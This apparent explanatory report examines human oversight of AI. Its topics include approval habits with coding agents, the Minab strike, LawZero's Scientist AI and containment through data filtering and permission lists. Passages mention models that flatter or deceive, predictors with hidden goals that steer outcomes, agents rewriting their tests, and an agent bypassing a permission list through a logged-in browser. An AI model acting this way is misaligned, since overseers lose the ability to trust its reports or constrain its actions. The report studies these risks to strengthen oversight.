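Other results are more encouraging. Okumura and colleagues (2026), whose study the Norwegian team discusses, found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years of using the software, although the experience they gained in that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, studied six doctors and found that training with the software improved the quality of trainees' later colonoscopies. Deskilling is a plausible risk that hospitals should measure, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is a general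 effect of medical AI.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Programmers who use coding agents face the same choice between checking each step and trusting the software. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy that analysed millions of interactions with its models, including those in its coding agent, Claude Code. Blockchain News reports that new users chose full automatic approval of the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% among people who had used the agent for 750 sessions. However, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose over the same range of experience, from about 5% to 9%.

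The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. The increase was smooth even when new models came out, so better models probably don't explain all of it, and users seem to have become more trusting. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that Claude Code requires approval of each action by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

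Fewer approvals need not mean less oversight, because people can approve an action without thinking about it. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93% of the agent's permission prompts, and somebody who sees dozens of prompts an hour may stop reading them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users instead let the agent run and step in when something looks unusual or the task is complex. They may be paying less attention to routine steps and more to important ones.

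The figures don't prove that this is happening. People sometimes interrupt to add a detail or because they have changed their minds, and experienced users may give the agent harder work that needs more correction. Those who disliked working with agents may have given up before their 750th session. Interrupting is useful only if the user can act in time or undo the damage. An approval prompt can stop a command that would delete a database, but someone watching the agent work may see the command only after it has run.

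Programmers also rely less on approving steps and more on evidence that the finished code works, such as passing tests and screenshots. Osmani describes this change in *Agentic Autonomy Levels* and notes that OpenAI's Codex can hand some final approvals to a separate reviewer agent. A good test is better protection than a hurried human approval, as long as the coding agent can't rewrite the test. But a company should not count a reviewer agent's approvals as human review.

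### The Minab school strike

Haste and misplaced trust may have contributed to a disaster in the Iran war, though AI's role is disputed. On the war's first day, in February 2026, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. US officials have told reporters that the strike was American. The Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps military staff choose and plan strikes, had recommended the site as a target.

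*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. US databases still listed the school as a military facility, although walls had separated it from the neighbouring base since about 2017. The officials said that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. They also said that striking more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours left less time to confirm each one. The Pentagon had cut its teams for preventing civilian harm to fewer than 20 people, none of whom reviewed the site before the launch. Even 20 people working on nothing else for 12 hours would have had under 15 minutes per target.

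Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence its software was at fault, and that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. An earlier article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), cited former military officials and others in reporting that analysts had missed visible changes in satellite images, and that the site had probably come from a target list compiled over decades. By late November the Pentagon still hadn't released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

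These accounts agree that the data were out of date but differ over whether trust in Maven made people less likely to notice. If the officials are right, some users thought the software was doing a check that its developer says it was never meant to do. Palantir has since added features that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and these have reportedly found some.

### What makes a review real

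Reviewers need enough time to check properly, so managers should set the workload by how long checking takes, not by how often reviewers agree. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. In randomised trials, software has helped doctors with tasks where they could check its output quickly, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy, but these trials don't show how much an extra minute would help with a harder check.

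Reviewers also need information that doesn't come from the system they are checking. At Minab, the school's website and its entry on Google Maps could have contradicted the military database. An explanation from the software is a poor substitute. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. Independent information was not enough for Dratsch's radiologists, who had the mammograms in front of them. The review therefore favours having doctors form their own view before they see the software's advice. This is sensible, but it takes time and gives up part of the saving that made the software attractive.

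A "reject" button alone doesn't give a reviewer the authority to refuse. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, a busy reviewer will tend to approve. Doctors face a legal version of this problem because they could be liable for following bad advice or for ignoring good advice. Sokol, in an opinion article that the review cites, advises them to record their reasons for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting one. That would at least make the two choices take equal effort.

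The usual measure of review, how often people agree with the software, is almost useless for detecting whether review has become a formality. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a perfect reviewer agrees 98% of the time, and one who approves everything unread agrees 100%. It is better to plant known errors among the real outputs and count how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Without planted errors, a test with 50 errors would take around 2,500 outputs at a 2% error rate, and somebody would have to find every error to know what the reviewer had missed. A firm also needs the catch rate to judge whether review is worth its cost.

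The strongest evidence that measurement helps comes from the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then compared its warnings with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays. It had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poorly it performed because each saw only one patient at a time.

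That evaluation exposed a bad model but didn't test a way to make reviewers better. A hospital could test one by randomly assigning some doctors to record their own diagnosis before seeing the software's, then comparing how many planted errors each group catches. It could also have the same doctors work without the software for a few days each year to see whether their own skill has declined.

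## Designs that separate prediction from action

A hospital can test its reviewers, but their time and patience are limited. Some researchers have looked for designs in which the most capable parts of an AI system never choose actions, so that less depends on a person noticing a mistake. One proposal is to divide the work among many limited services. Another is to train a single, very knowledgeable model that only estimates probabilities.

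### Many services instead of one agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that AI could become able to do almost anything without the single self-improving agent that much early writing about superintelligence imagined. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, general intelligence belongs to a collection of services, such as translation and engineering design, some of which develop new services. If people want an ability that no existing service offers, a development service builds a product for it, and people can test the product before they use it. The product doesn't need to improve itself, just as AlphaFold doesn't contain the software that trained it.

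Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in one text, produces another, and then stops. It could use superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry or psychology to choose better words. But if its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, it will spend its computing time only on translating. A system can therefore have broad knowledge without acting broadly or pursuing a long-term strategy.

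Drexler expected agents to remain, because people would want systems that plan and act, and the services could include stable agents built for particular tasks. But he thought agents with an open-ended ability to transform themselves would add little to what services already provided, so the incentive to build them would be "remarkably small". He also expected competition to push companies and armies to hand over tactical decisions to AI, where speed is critical, but not strategic ones. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and are less urgent, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting on it.

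### How the forecast has held up

Drexler was right that AI would increasingly automate its own development through ordinary research. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google research agent that beat the best human result on 86 of 107 AI research problems, with an average relative improvement of 25.2%. The agent works on problems people pose, much like the task-focused agents Drexler allowed for. Assistants that call AlphaFold or a weather model also resemble a collection of services.

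But the component that coordinates those services is usually a general model, whereas Drexler thought that specialisation had robust advantages and expected developers to build broad abilities by combining narrower ones. Training on text has produced single models that can translate, write software and prove theorems, and in Olympiad mathematics a general model replaced the specialised ones. A company can now offer a translation service by giving a general model a few lines of instructions. That service is as limited as Drexler's translator, but different instructions would make the same model do something else.

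Dividing work among many systems doesn't solve this problem if each system is itself a general agent. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a 12-week experiment in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote studies, reviewed each other's work, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms that they had created themselves. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so a weakness in those models could have affected authors and reviewers alike. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of agents among four possible routes to superintelligence, whereas Drexler presented the use of many systems mainly as a way to avoid depending on one powerful agent.

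The distinction between tactical and strategic decisions has held up better, since people still choose the goals in projects such as Google's peptide search. But it leaves out the many decisions that are neither urgent nor strategic, such as Utah's prescription renewals. A renewal can usually wait a day for a doctor, but the doctor's time costs money, so companies have a reason to automate such decisions even when speed gives them no advantage.

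### A predictor with no stake in the answer

AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Its main project is the Scientist AI, a system meant to have broad knowledge but no goals. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). LawZero wants to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

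In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out the design and a mathematical argument for its safety. They worry that ordinary training gives language models goals nobody intended. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Developers then reward it for answers people like, which can teach it to flatter or deceive them.

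To avoid this imitation, the Scientist AI would learn from text that software has first sorted into facts and claims. Direct measurements, proven theorems and program outputs count as facts. The software would record almost everything else as a claim made by a particular source at a particular time. For example, it would record the statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s² as a claim made by the Flat Earth Society's website in 2025. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation.

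The predictor then estimates whether each claim is true. Suppose a supplier's brochure says that an enzyme survives at 70°C. Before seeing the brochure, the predictor gives this a 30% chance. It also estimates that the supplier would print the claim 90% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the claim is true, given the brochure, is

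(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 56%.

This updated probability is called a posterior. To predict something else, such as whether an experiment will succeed, the system averages over the possible explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, describes this average, which for a question *x*, an answer *y* and data *D* is

P(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *T*) × P(*T* | *D*),

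where the sum runs over all theories *T*. If an enzyme that survives at 70°C works in 80% of experiments at that temperature, and one that doesn't survive never works, the predicted chance of success is 0.56 × 0.8, or about 45%.

No computer could do this exactly for every theory about the world, so a neural network, *Q*, learns to approximate the answer. A second component, the Explainer, can suggest statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof, and *Q* estimates how likely each one is. When a source makes a claim, one of the Explainer's possible explanations must be that the claim is true. This is meant to help *Q* learn about the world and not just about what people say.

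### Training that ignores the effects of answers

Trying to predict accurately can create an incentive to influence the outcome. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who wants to forecast the result correctly and could do so by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A predictor could similarly learn to make forecasts that help bring about the predicted events if its developers scored it on events its forecasts had influenced.

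Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that it must never reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rules out training on users' approval. It also rules out releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts come true most often. Developers can add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary records.

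Their formal version considers every way, σ, of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If *J* is the training objective, it must satisfy

*J*(*Q*) = *J*(σ*Q*)

for every σ, so it can't prefer one of two futures that differ only in their labels. The updates to the network during training must have the same symmetry.

In one of their examples, a number *z* moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the published forecast affects which way it goes. Let *b*(*z*) be how strongly the forecast favors an upward move. The symmetry requires *b*(−*z*) = −*b*(*z*), so the predictor can't favor upward moves at both 3 and −3, as it would have to do to steer *z* towards 5 from every starting point. It could still steer *z* towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist in the real world, a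 question that Bengio and colleagues leave open.

The predictor can still forecast the effects of its answers when someone asks, which matters when forecasts are self-fulfilling. If a system announces a 5% chance that a bank will fail, customers may leave their money there and the forecast may be accurate. If it announces 90%, they may withdraw it and make that forecast accurate too. Because both forecasts could be accurate, choosing which to publish requires another criterion. The design leaves the choice to the scaffold, which must follow an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the forecast with the lower predicted harm. The choice still affects what happens to the bank, but people can at least see who made the rule.

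### One query from start to finish

LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system would handle the question as follows:

1. The predictor has already learned from contextualised chemistry data, in which measurements count as facts and most other statements as claims.
2. It estimates a 55% chance that the method works. The scaffold doesn't show this number to the user yet.
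3. The scaffold has the predictor estimate the chance that releasing the number would lead to a harm that the designers have specified. In LawZero's example, this is 30%.
4. The predictor also estimates the chance of the same harm if the user gets no answer. Suppose this is 1%.
5. The scaffold compares the two risks. The increase is above its threshold, so the user sees only "noprediction".

The comparison uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a probability *p*. Here the increase is

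ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) − ln(0.01 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 3.7.

If the designers had set the threshold at 0.5, the system would withhold the answer by a wide margin. But if the chance of harm were already 29% without an answer, answering would increase it by only 0.05, and the system would release the number to a very dangerous user. The guardrail measures how much an answer adds to the risk, not how risky the situation already is. It also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be wrong if a doctor urgently needs to know a dose.

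Small increases can also add up. If 40 answers each raised the log-odds by 0.1, each would stay below a threshold of 0.5, but together they would raise a 1% risk to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving the system a total risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

### What the safety theorem bounds

The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a predictor with a hidden goal could report that a dangerous answer was safe. The main theorem (5.26) limits the probability that training produces such a predictor:

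ν_t(A) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

*A* is the set of dangerous predictors. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The left side, ν_t(A), is the probability that the predictor is in this set after *t* steps of training.

To define the right side, Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the honest posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad limits the factor by which training can increase the share of dangerous predictors within a band. The bound holds because the share after training is at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, so it is also at most that across all the bands combined.

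For example, if at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band, and training can multiply that share by at most 1,000, the probability of a dangerous result is at most one in a million. If training could multiply the share by a billion, the theorem's upper bound would be 1, which is no assurance. Nobody can directly compute either the share of dangerous predictors or the limit on how much training can multiply it.

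The theorem itself assumes only that a finite C_bad exists and that training can't reach kinds of predictor that had zero probability at the start. A useful safety guarantee needs more:

- Dangerous predictors must be very rare in every band.
- Training must be consequence-invariant, so that nothing in it deliberately favors them.
- Nobody can have chosen the data or the prior to produce a harmful result.
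- The guardrail must be safe when it uses the honest posterior, including over a long series of answers.

Even then, the theorem measures danger by the honest posterior, not by actual outcomes. If the training data contain no sign that a chemical is toxic, an answer that matches the honest posterior could still be disastrous, and the predictor would not count as dangerous under the theorem.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

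Bengio and colleagues argue that predictors that cause serious harm would be rare, because such harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. To cause severe harm to 100 healthy users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

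The paper gives this number only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume independence. But the size of the number comes almost entirely from assuming independence. A single flaw, such as failing to model how flattery can harm people, might lead a predictor to approve all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the dangerous share would be at least 1%.

Bengio and colleagues' partial answer is that a general misunderstanding of flattery would conflict with much of the training data and so increase the predictor's loss. They also require training to give a minimum weight to questions about harm. This should work well for dangers that many records describe, but it is less reassuring for slow or unfamiliar harms, where a false belief may contradict little of the data. They acknowledge that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors barely affect the loss.

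Testing can refute the argument more easily than confirm it. Researchers could train many predictors and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would show that R_shell or C_bad was too large, but finding none would prove little. Researchers also can't measure what share of accurate predictors are dangerous by generating random networks, because almost none would predict well. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing methods physicists use to study rare states.

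A simpler theorem doesn't need the limit on C_bad. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the honest posterior, so it becomes safe if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail. The theorem doesn't establish how much computing power is enough.

### What LawZero has yet to build

Contextualisation is the largest missing piece. Bengio and colleagues list what it must do but provide no algorithm. Software would have to sort an enormous amount of text correctly, including sarcasm, fiction, and articles that mix measurements with opinion. If it filed a false claim as a fact, the predictor would treat the claim as an observation. An attacker who could influence the sorting could exploit such errors.

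The predictor also can't start from an existing language model, because it must learn only from contextualised data. LawZero would therefore have to pay to train a new model. Bengio and colleagues think experiments with adapted language models could still provide evidence for the approach. They have not worked out how to find out what a model knows but can't or doesn't put into words. Their guarantee also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or groups of predictors that interact.

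So far the case for the Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page studies existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could often answer perfectly. Since developers sometimes use one of these disturbances during training, a model might be able to tell when it is being trained. This finding is relevant to the risks LawZero wants to avoid, but the experiment doesn't test whether the Scientist AI would avoid them.

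More direct evidence may come soon. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

### Whether it could compete

Bengio and colleagues take seriously the objection that a system that only predicts would lose to one that acts. Gwern made a version of this argument, claiming that systems learn more if they choose what to try. Zitnik likewise argues that AI for biomedical research must learn over days to months from sparse, delayed and noisy results. ScientistTwo shows how well an agent can already do in a field where it can test its ideas by running code.

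They reply that the whole system can act even though the predictor doesn't. The scaffold can search the web, query a database or run a program, then give the result to the predictor as information for the current question. New documents must go through contextualisation first. If developers train a component to choose tools, they should reward it for making the predictions more accurate, not for changing the world.

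This would work well for something like Google's aptamer experiments. The predictor could rate 1,000 candidate molecules, and the scaffold could send the best ones to a laboratory and give the predictor the measurements for the next round. The rounds are slow enough that pausing to process the new data would add little delay.

The reply is weaker for coding, where much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training the design forbids for the predictor. The predictor might make up for this with better judgement, but nobody has shown that it would. The paper shows that a disinterested predictor could be part of a useful system, but it doesn't show that customers would choose that system over an ordinary agent.

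LawZero's first intended product avoids much of this competition. It is a guardrail for other companies' agents, such as those built on Claude or Gemini, and it would block any action whose estimated risk was too high. It would have to estimate risk at least twice for each action, but it could do so far faster than a human reviewer, so companies would have less reason to remove it than to remove human review. They might also have less reason to keep the human reviewer, so a successful guardrail could make agents safer while speeding up the move from AI that advises to AI that acts.

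Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the predictor in an agent, and they don't claim that such an agent would be safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions as one of its current research directions.

### Broad competence on a protein model's terms

AlphaFold achieves much of what the Scientist AI is designed for without a theorem. Its developers trained it on measured structures, so they did not have to separate facts from claims. Its training did not reward influencing biologists, and its output cannot express a plan.

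A broad predictor could probably share the second of these protections, since its developers can also train it on fixed data and ignore the effects of its answers. It can't share the first, because most human knowledge exists as things people have said, so it depends heavily on contextualisation.

The limit on outputs also protects much less in a broad system. The Scientist AI's basic output is a single probability, which is even simpler than a protein structure. But a question can contain a plan, and a short program can turn the answers into actions:

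```
for each candidate plan:
    score = predictor("the goal will be achieved", given the plan)
carry out the plan with the highest score
```

This program could choose only among proteins if its predictor were AlphaFold. The Scientist AI would let it choose among any plans someone can describe in words, including Armstrong's plan of turning the tool itself into an agent. The guardrail might block such a plan, but whoever writes the program decides whether to include the guardrail.

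Outsiders would also find the Scientist AI's safety harder to verify than AlphaFold's. Anyone can open an AlphaFold output file and see that it contains atomic coordinates. To check that a broad predictor's answers are not aimed at influencing events, outsiders would need to know how its developers prepared the data, what they rewarded during training and how they chose the version they released.

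## Limiting data, access and connections

AlphaFold can't write a plan because it learned only about proteins. Developers can set limits like this on purpose, without inventing a new kind of AI. They can leave subjects out of a model's training data, restrict who may use the model, or restrict which programs it can reach. Such limits are called capability containment. Leaving out data narrows a model's knowledge and rules about access mainly prevent misuse, but only limits on connections stop a system from acting.

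### What the model learns from

Evo 2, a model of DNA, learned to predict the next letter in a genome from about 9 trillion letters of genetic code. It can judge whether a mutation is likely to do harm, and it can write new sequences. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data described in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. They wanted to publish the model without helping anyone design human viruses.

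The researchers then tested Evo 2 on the excluded viruses. It predicted their DNA poorly. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in experiments, although it was competitive with leading protein models on bacterial and human proteins. When testers tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the output was effectively random.

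Without an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, these tests can't show how much of the weakness came from the exclusion. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with smaller models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained pairs of protein models with and without viral proteins, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). One test measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory results. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the filtered models. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Filtered models therefore gained 36% as much from greater size as unfiltered models did on viral proteins (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and 99% as much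 on other proteins.

The filter doesn't hinder a laboratory that studies plant enzymes, but a laboratory developing a vaccine may need the ability that the filter removed. The tests measure skill with viral proteins, and nobody yet has a good way to convert those scores into a level of danger.

Filtering works on language models too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. This added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, and they saw no loss in unrelated abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model handled medical text about as well as an unfiltered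 model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to cutting the computing about thirtyfold.

A developer who notices the problem only after training can try unlearning, which is further training meant to erase a subject. This avoids retraining from scratch, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a large model. But *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) warns that unlearning can badly damage harmless knowledge close to the erased subject while scores on broad tests stay high, so the developer may not notice. Unlearning is also less durable than filtering the training data. In Rathi and Radford's tests, filtering was ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method against deliberate attempts to restore the missing ability, and O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as robust as safeguards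 added after training. Even so, Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is not a robust safeguard by itself, because someone with the model's weights, the relevant data and modest computing resources can reverse it.

Filtering also narrows a model less than one might expect. Evo 2 still covers every domain of life after filtering, and a language model trained without data on dangerous biology can still write software. Only a developer can limit a model's training data, and it must do so before or during training.

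*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds small modules to a language model and trains each mainly on one sensitive subject. The developer can then switch off the virology module for most customers and leave it on for approved ones, such as the vaccine laboratory. With a module off, the model performed about as badly on that subject as a model trained without the data. A developer offering five versions would train one model instead of five. The largest model in the study had 5 billion parameters, so the method has not yet been shown to work at commercial scale.

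### Who may use the model

Google DeepMind has already loosened its terms for AlphaFold 3 once. When it launched the model in May 2024, scientists could use it only through a website, AlphaFold Server. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard et al., 2024) says that the company consulted more than 50 experts and judged the model safe to release. *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open* (Human Progress), which quotes *Nature*, reports that the company also said the website balanced research access against its commercial interests, and that Isomorphic Labs was using the model to look for drugs. Scientists objected that they couldn't reproduce the results without the code and weights. DeepMind then published the code and began giving the weights to academics on request.

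Google DeepMind's request form for the AlphaFold 3 weights sets out the conditions for access. Applicants must belong to a non-commercial organisation, and Google decides at its sole discretion, usually within three working days. Recipients may not share the weights outside their organisation, and each copy contains a unique identifier that helps Google investigate violations. Researchers still work under these terms. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (November 2026), which tests whether AlphaFold 3 gives the same answers on different chips, was released with the model's predictions but not its weights. Some of its runs used an unofficial patch that Google had not reviewed, which shows that licensed users can freely change the software around the model.

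The website is more restrictive. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* gives a quota of 30 jobs a day, and according to *Protein Set Transformer*, DeepMind blocks predictions for certain viral proteins there. Users also may not put the results into docking or screening tools, which test whether small molecules are likely to attach to a protein. This contractual limit on connections probably has more to do with Isomorphic's business than with safety, but it keeps the website's predictions out of one kind of automated drug search.

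OpenAI keeps GPT-Rosalind's weights private and sells access to approved organisations. These organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments. At first only American companies could apply, but in September 2026 OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide. The restrictions don't reduce the model's performance for approved customers, but they disadvantage everyone who doesn't qualify or has to wait.

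| | AlphaFold 3 weights | GPT-Rosalind | Evo 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can get it | Non-commercial organisations that Google approves | Organisations that OpenAI approves | Anyone |
| Where it runs | On the user's computers | On OpenAI's computers | On the user's computers |
| How the developer enforces its terms | A contract and traceable files | By cutting off the customer | It has almost no means to do so |

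OpenAI restricts connections much less than the model itself. The plugin that links its models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools is free, and OpenAI lets anyone use it with its ordinary models.

### Open weights

Brixi and colleagues published Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computer and connect it to any AI assistant, or write a loop that calls it thousands of times. These calls don't pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can't see or stop them. The developer can change the terms for the next version but can't recall the copies people already have.

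A licence can forbid particular uses, but enforcing it requires someone to discover a violation and go to court. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged military use of Meta's open models, which their licence prohibited, as evidence that legal terms give little practical security. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that biological models have no representation of a user's intent and so cannot refuse a request, which means that preventing misuse depends mostly on outside controls.

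Most biological models have few such controls. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey in which only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. In another study it cites, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both fully open and highly open to misuse.

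Open weights can also help people who want a tool to stay narrow. A laboratory with its own copy of a structure predictor can run it for years on a computer with no internet connection, even if the developer retires the model or starts selling it only as part of an assistant. Each user, rather than the developer, decides what their copy is connected to.

### What an agent can reach

An organisation that runs an agent can restrict it without changing the model, by controlling which programs it can call. Computer security has a long-established principle for this, least privilege, which Roland and colleagues extend to a model's knowledge. It means granting only the permissions that a task requires. Four controls put it into practice:

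- A permission list names the tools that an agent may call. The scaffold checks each tool call against the list and runs nothing else, whatever the model writes.
- Read-only access, which the database has to enforce, lets the agent look up records but not change or delete them.
- Isolated execution means running the agent's code on a separate computer, often a simulated one, that can't reach the organisation's files or the internet. A faulty program can then damage only a machine that the organisation can throw away.
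- Separate approval keeps physical steps, such as buying DNA or starting a laboratory robot, behind an account that the agent can't use. A person has to log in and take the step.

These controls matter more as agents gain access to laboratories. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that agents connected to laboratory equipment need safeguards on the whole system as well as the model. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents' biological skills, suggests tiered user access to the ability to program liquid-handling robots.

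### An agent that can query but not order

Suppose that the biochemist who wants a more heat-resistant enzyme gives an assistant these permissions:

```
allow   predict_structure   sequence in, coordinates out
allow   search_papers       read-only
allow   run_code            isolated computer, no internet
allow   save_draft          one folder
refuse  everything else
```

The project would then go like this:

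1. The assistant changes a few amino acids, calls the structure model and repeats this for 300 versions of the enzyme.
2. It picks the best version and issues a tool call to order the DNA.
3. The scaffold doesn't find an ordering tool on the list, so it runs nothing and returns an error.
4. The assistant saves a draft order in the folder and tells the biochemist that it is ready.
5. The biochemist checks the draft, then logs in to the supplier's website with a password that the assistant has never had.
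6. The supplier screens the sequence before making the DNA.

Leaving the purchase to the biochemist adds very little time. If each prediction takes 7 seconds, 300 predictions take 35 minutes, and checking the order takes another 10. If the biochemist also had to approve every prediction, at a minute each, that would add five hours.

One broad entry in a permission list can let an assistant do what the list was meant to prevent. If the laboratory added a web browser in which the biochemist was already logged in to the supplier's site, the assistant could order the DNA without an ordering tool. An email account might be enough, since the assistant could ask a colleague to buy it. A new connection can also undo a limit on data. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when a search tool or another source supplied it.

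The supplier's check in the last step doesn't depend on the laboratory's settings. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a group of companies that make DNA, have committed to screening customers' orders, as Griffin and colleagues noted in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes work on a watermark that could help suppliers spot risky AI-generated sequences. *BioFirewall* (2026) proposes checking earlier, by screening agents' genetic designs before anyone builds them.

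### Safeguards against misuse don't limit autonomy

Data filters, access programmes and DNA screening are meant to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them. They do very little to keep well-meaning people in charge of their own software. For example, a company that wants a better laundry enzyme has no use for viral data, so a filtered model suits it. The company could get OpenAI's approval, pass every DNA screen with its harmless orders, and then let its agent decide which enzymes to design, order and test for a month while nobody reads the results.

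Trusted access can even speed this up. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind to approved customers inside Codex, and Google DeepMind is giving trusted partners agents as well as models. An organisation that proves it is responsible therefore gets a more capable agent rather than a tool that only advises. At the enzyme company, only a limit on connections would have forced the agent to stop and wait for somebody.

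### When the customer can go elsewhere

A filter restricts only the developer that applies it. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* describes another group's models, which were trained on data that includes human pathogens. The group defends this choice by saying that its models produce numerical summaries for analysis and don't write new sequences. This is a reasonable argument for limiting outputs instead of data, but a customer who dislikes one developer's filter can then look for a model without it.

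Filtering would survive competition better if the data were hard to get. Maiwald and colleagues found that their models needed examples from a viral family to become good at predicting its proteins, and learned little about it from other families. Controlling access to a small amount of data could therefore limit a specific capability for every developer at once. However, most of the relevant data for protein models are already public.

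Access restrictions work only while the restricted model is clearly better than the alternatives. Griffin and colleagues considered AlphaFold 3 safe partly because it added no material risk compared with other readily available structure predictors. But if good alternatives are readily available, a company that Google turns away can use one. Restricting a model that is well ahead can at least delay the spread of its capabilities. *The time window before biological AI spreads* calls this delay the embargo window and argues that governments and developers should use it to evaluate what the model can do.

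Limits on connections depend less on the supplier, because the customer can apply them to almost any model. A laboratory that wants its agent to stop before placing an order can keep that rule when it changes models. But a laboratory that finds the rule annoying can delete it in minutes, and a software company that blocks its product from placing orders may lose customers to a competitor that allows it.

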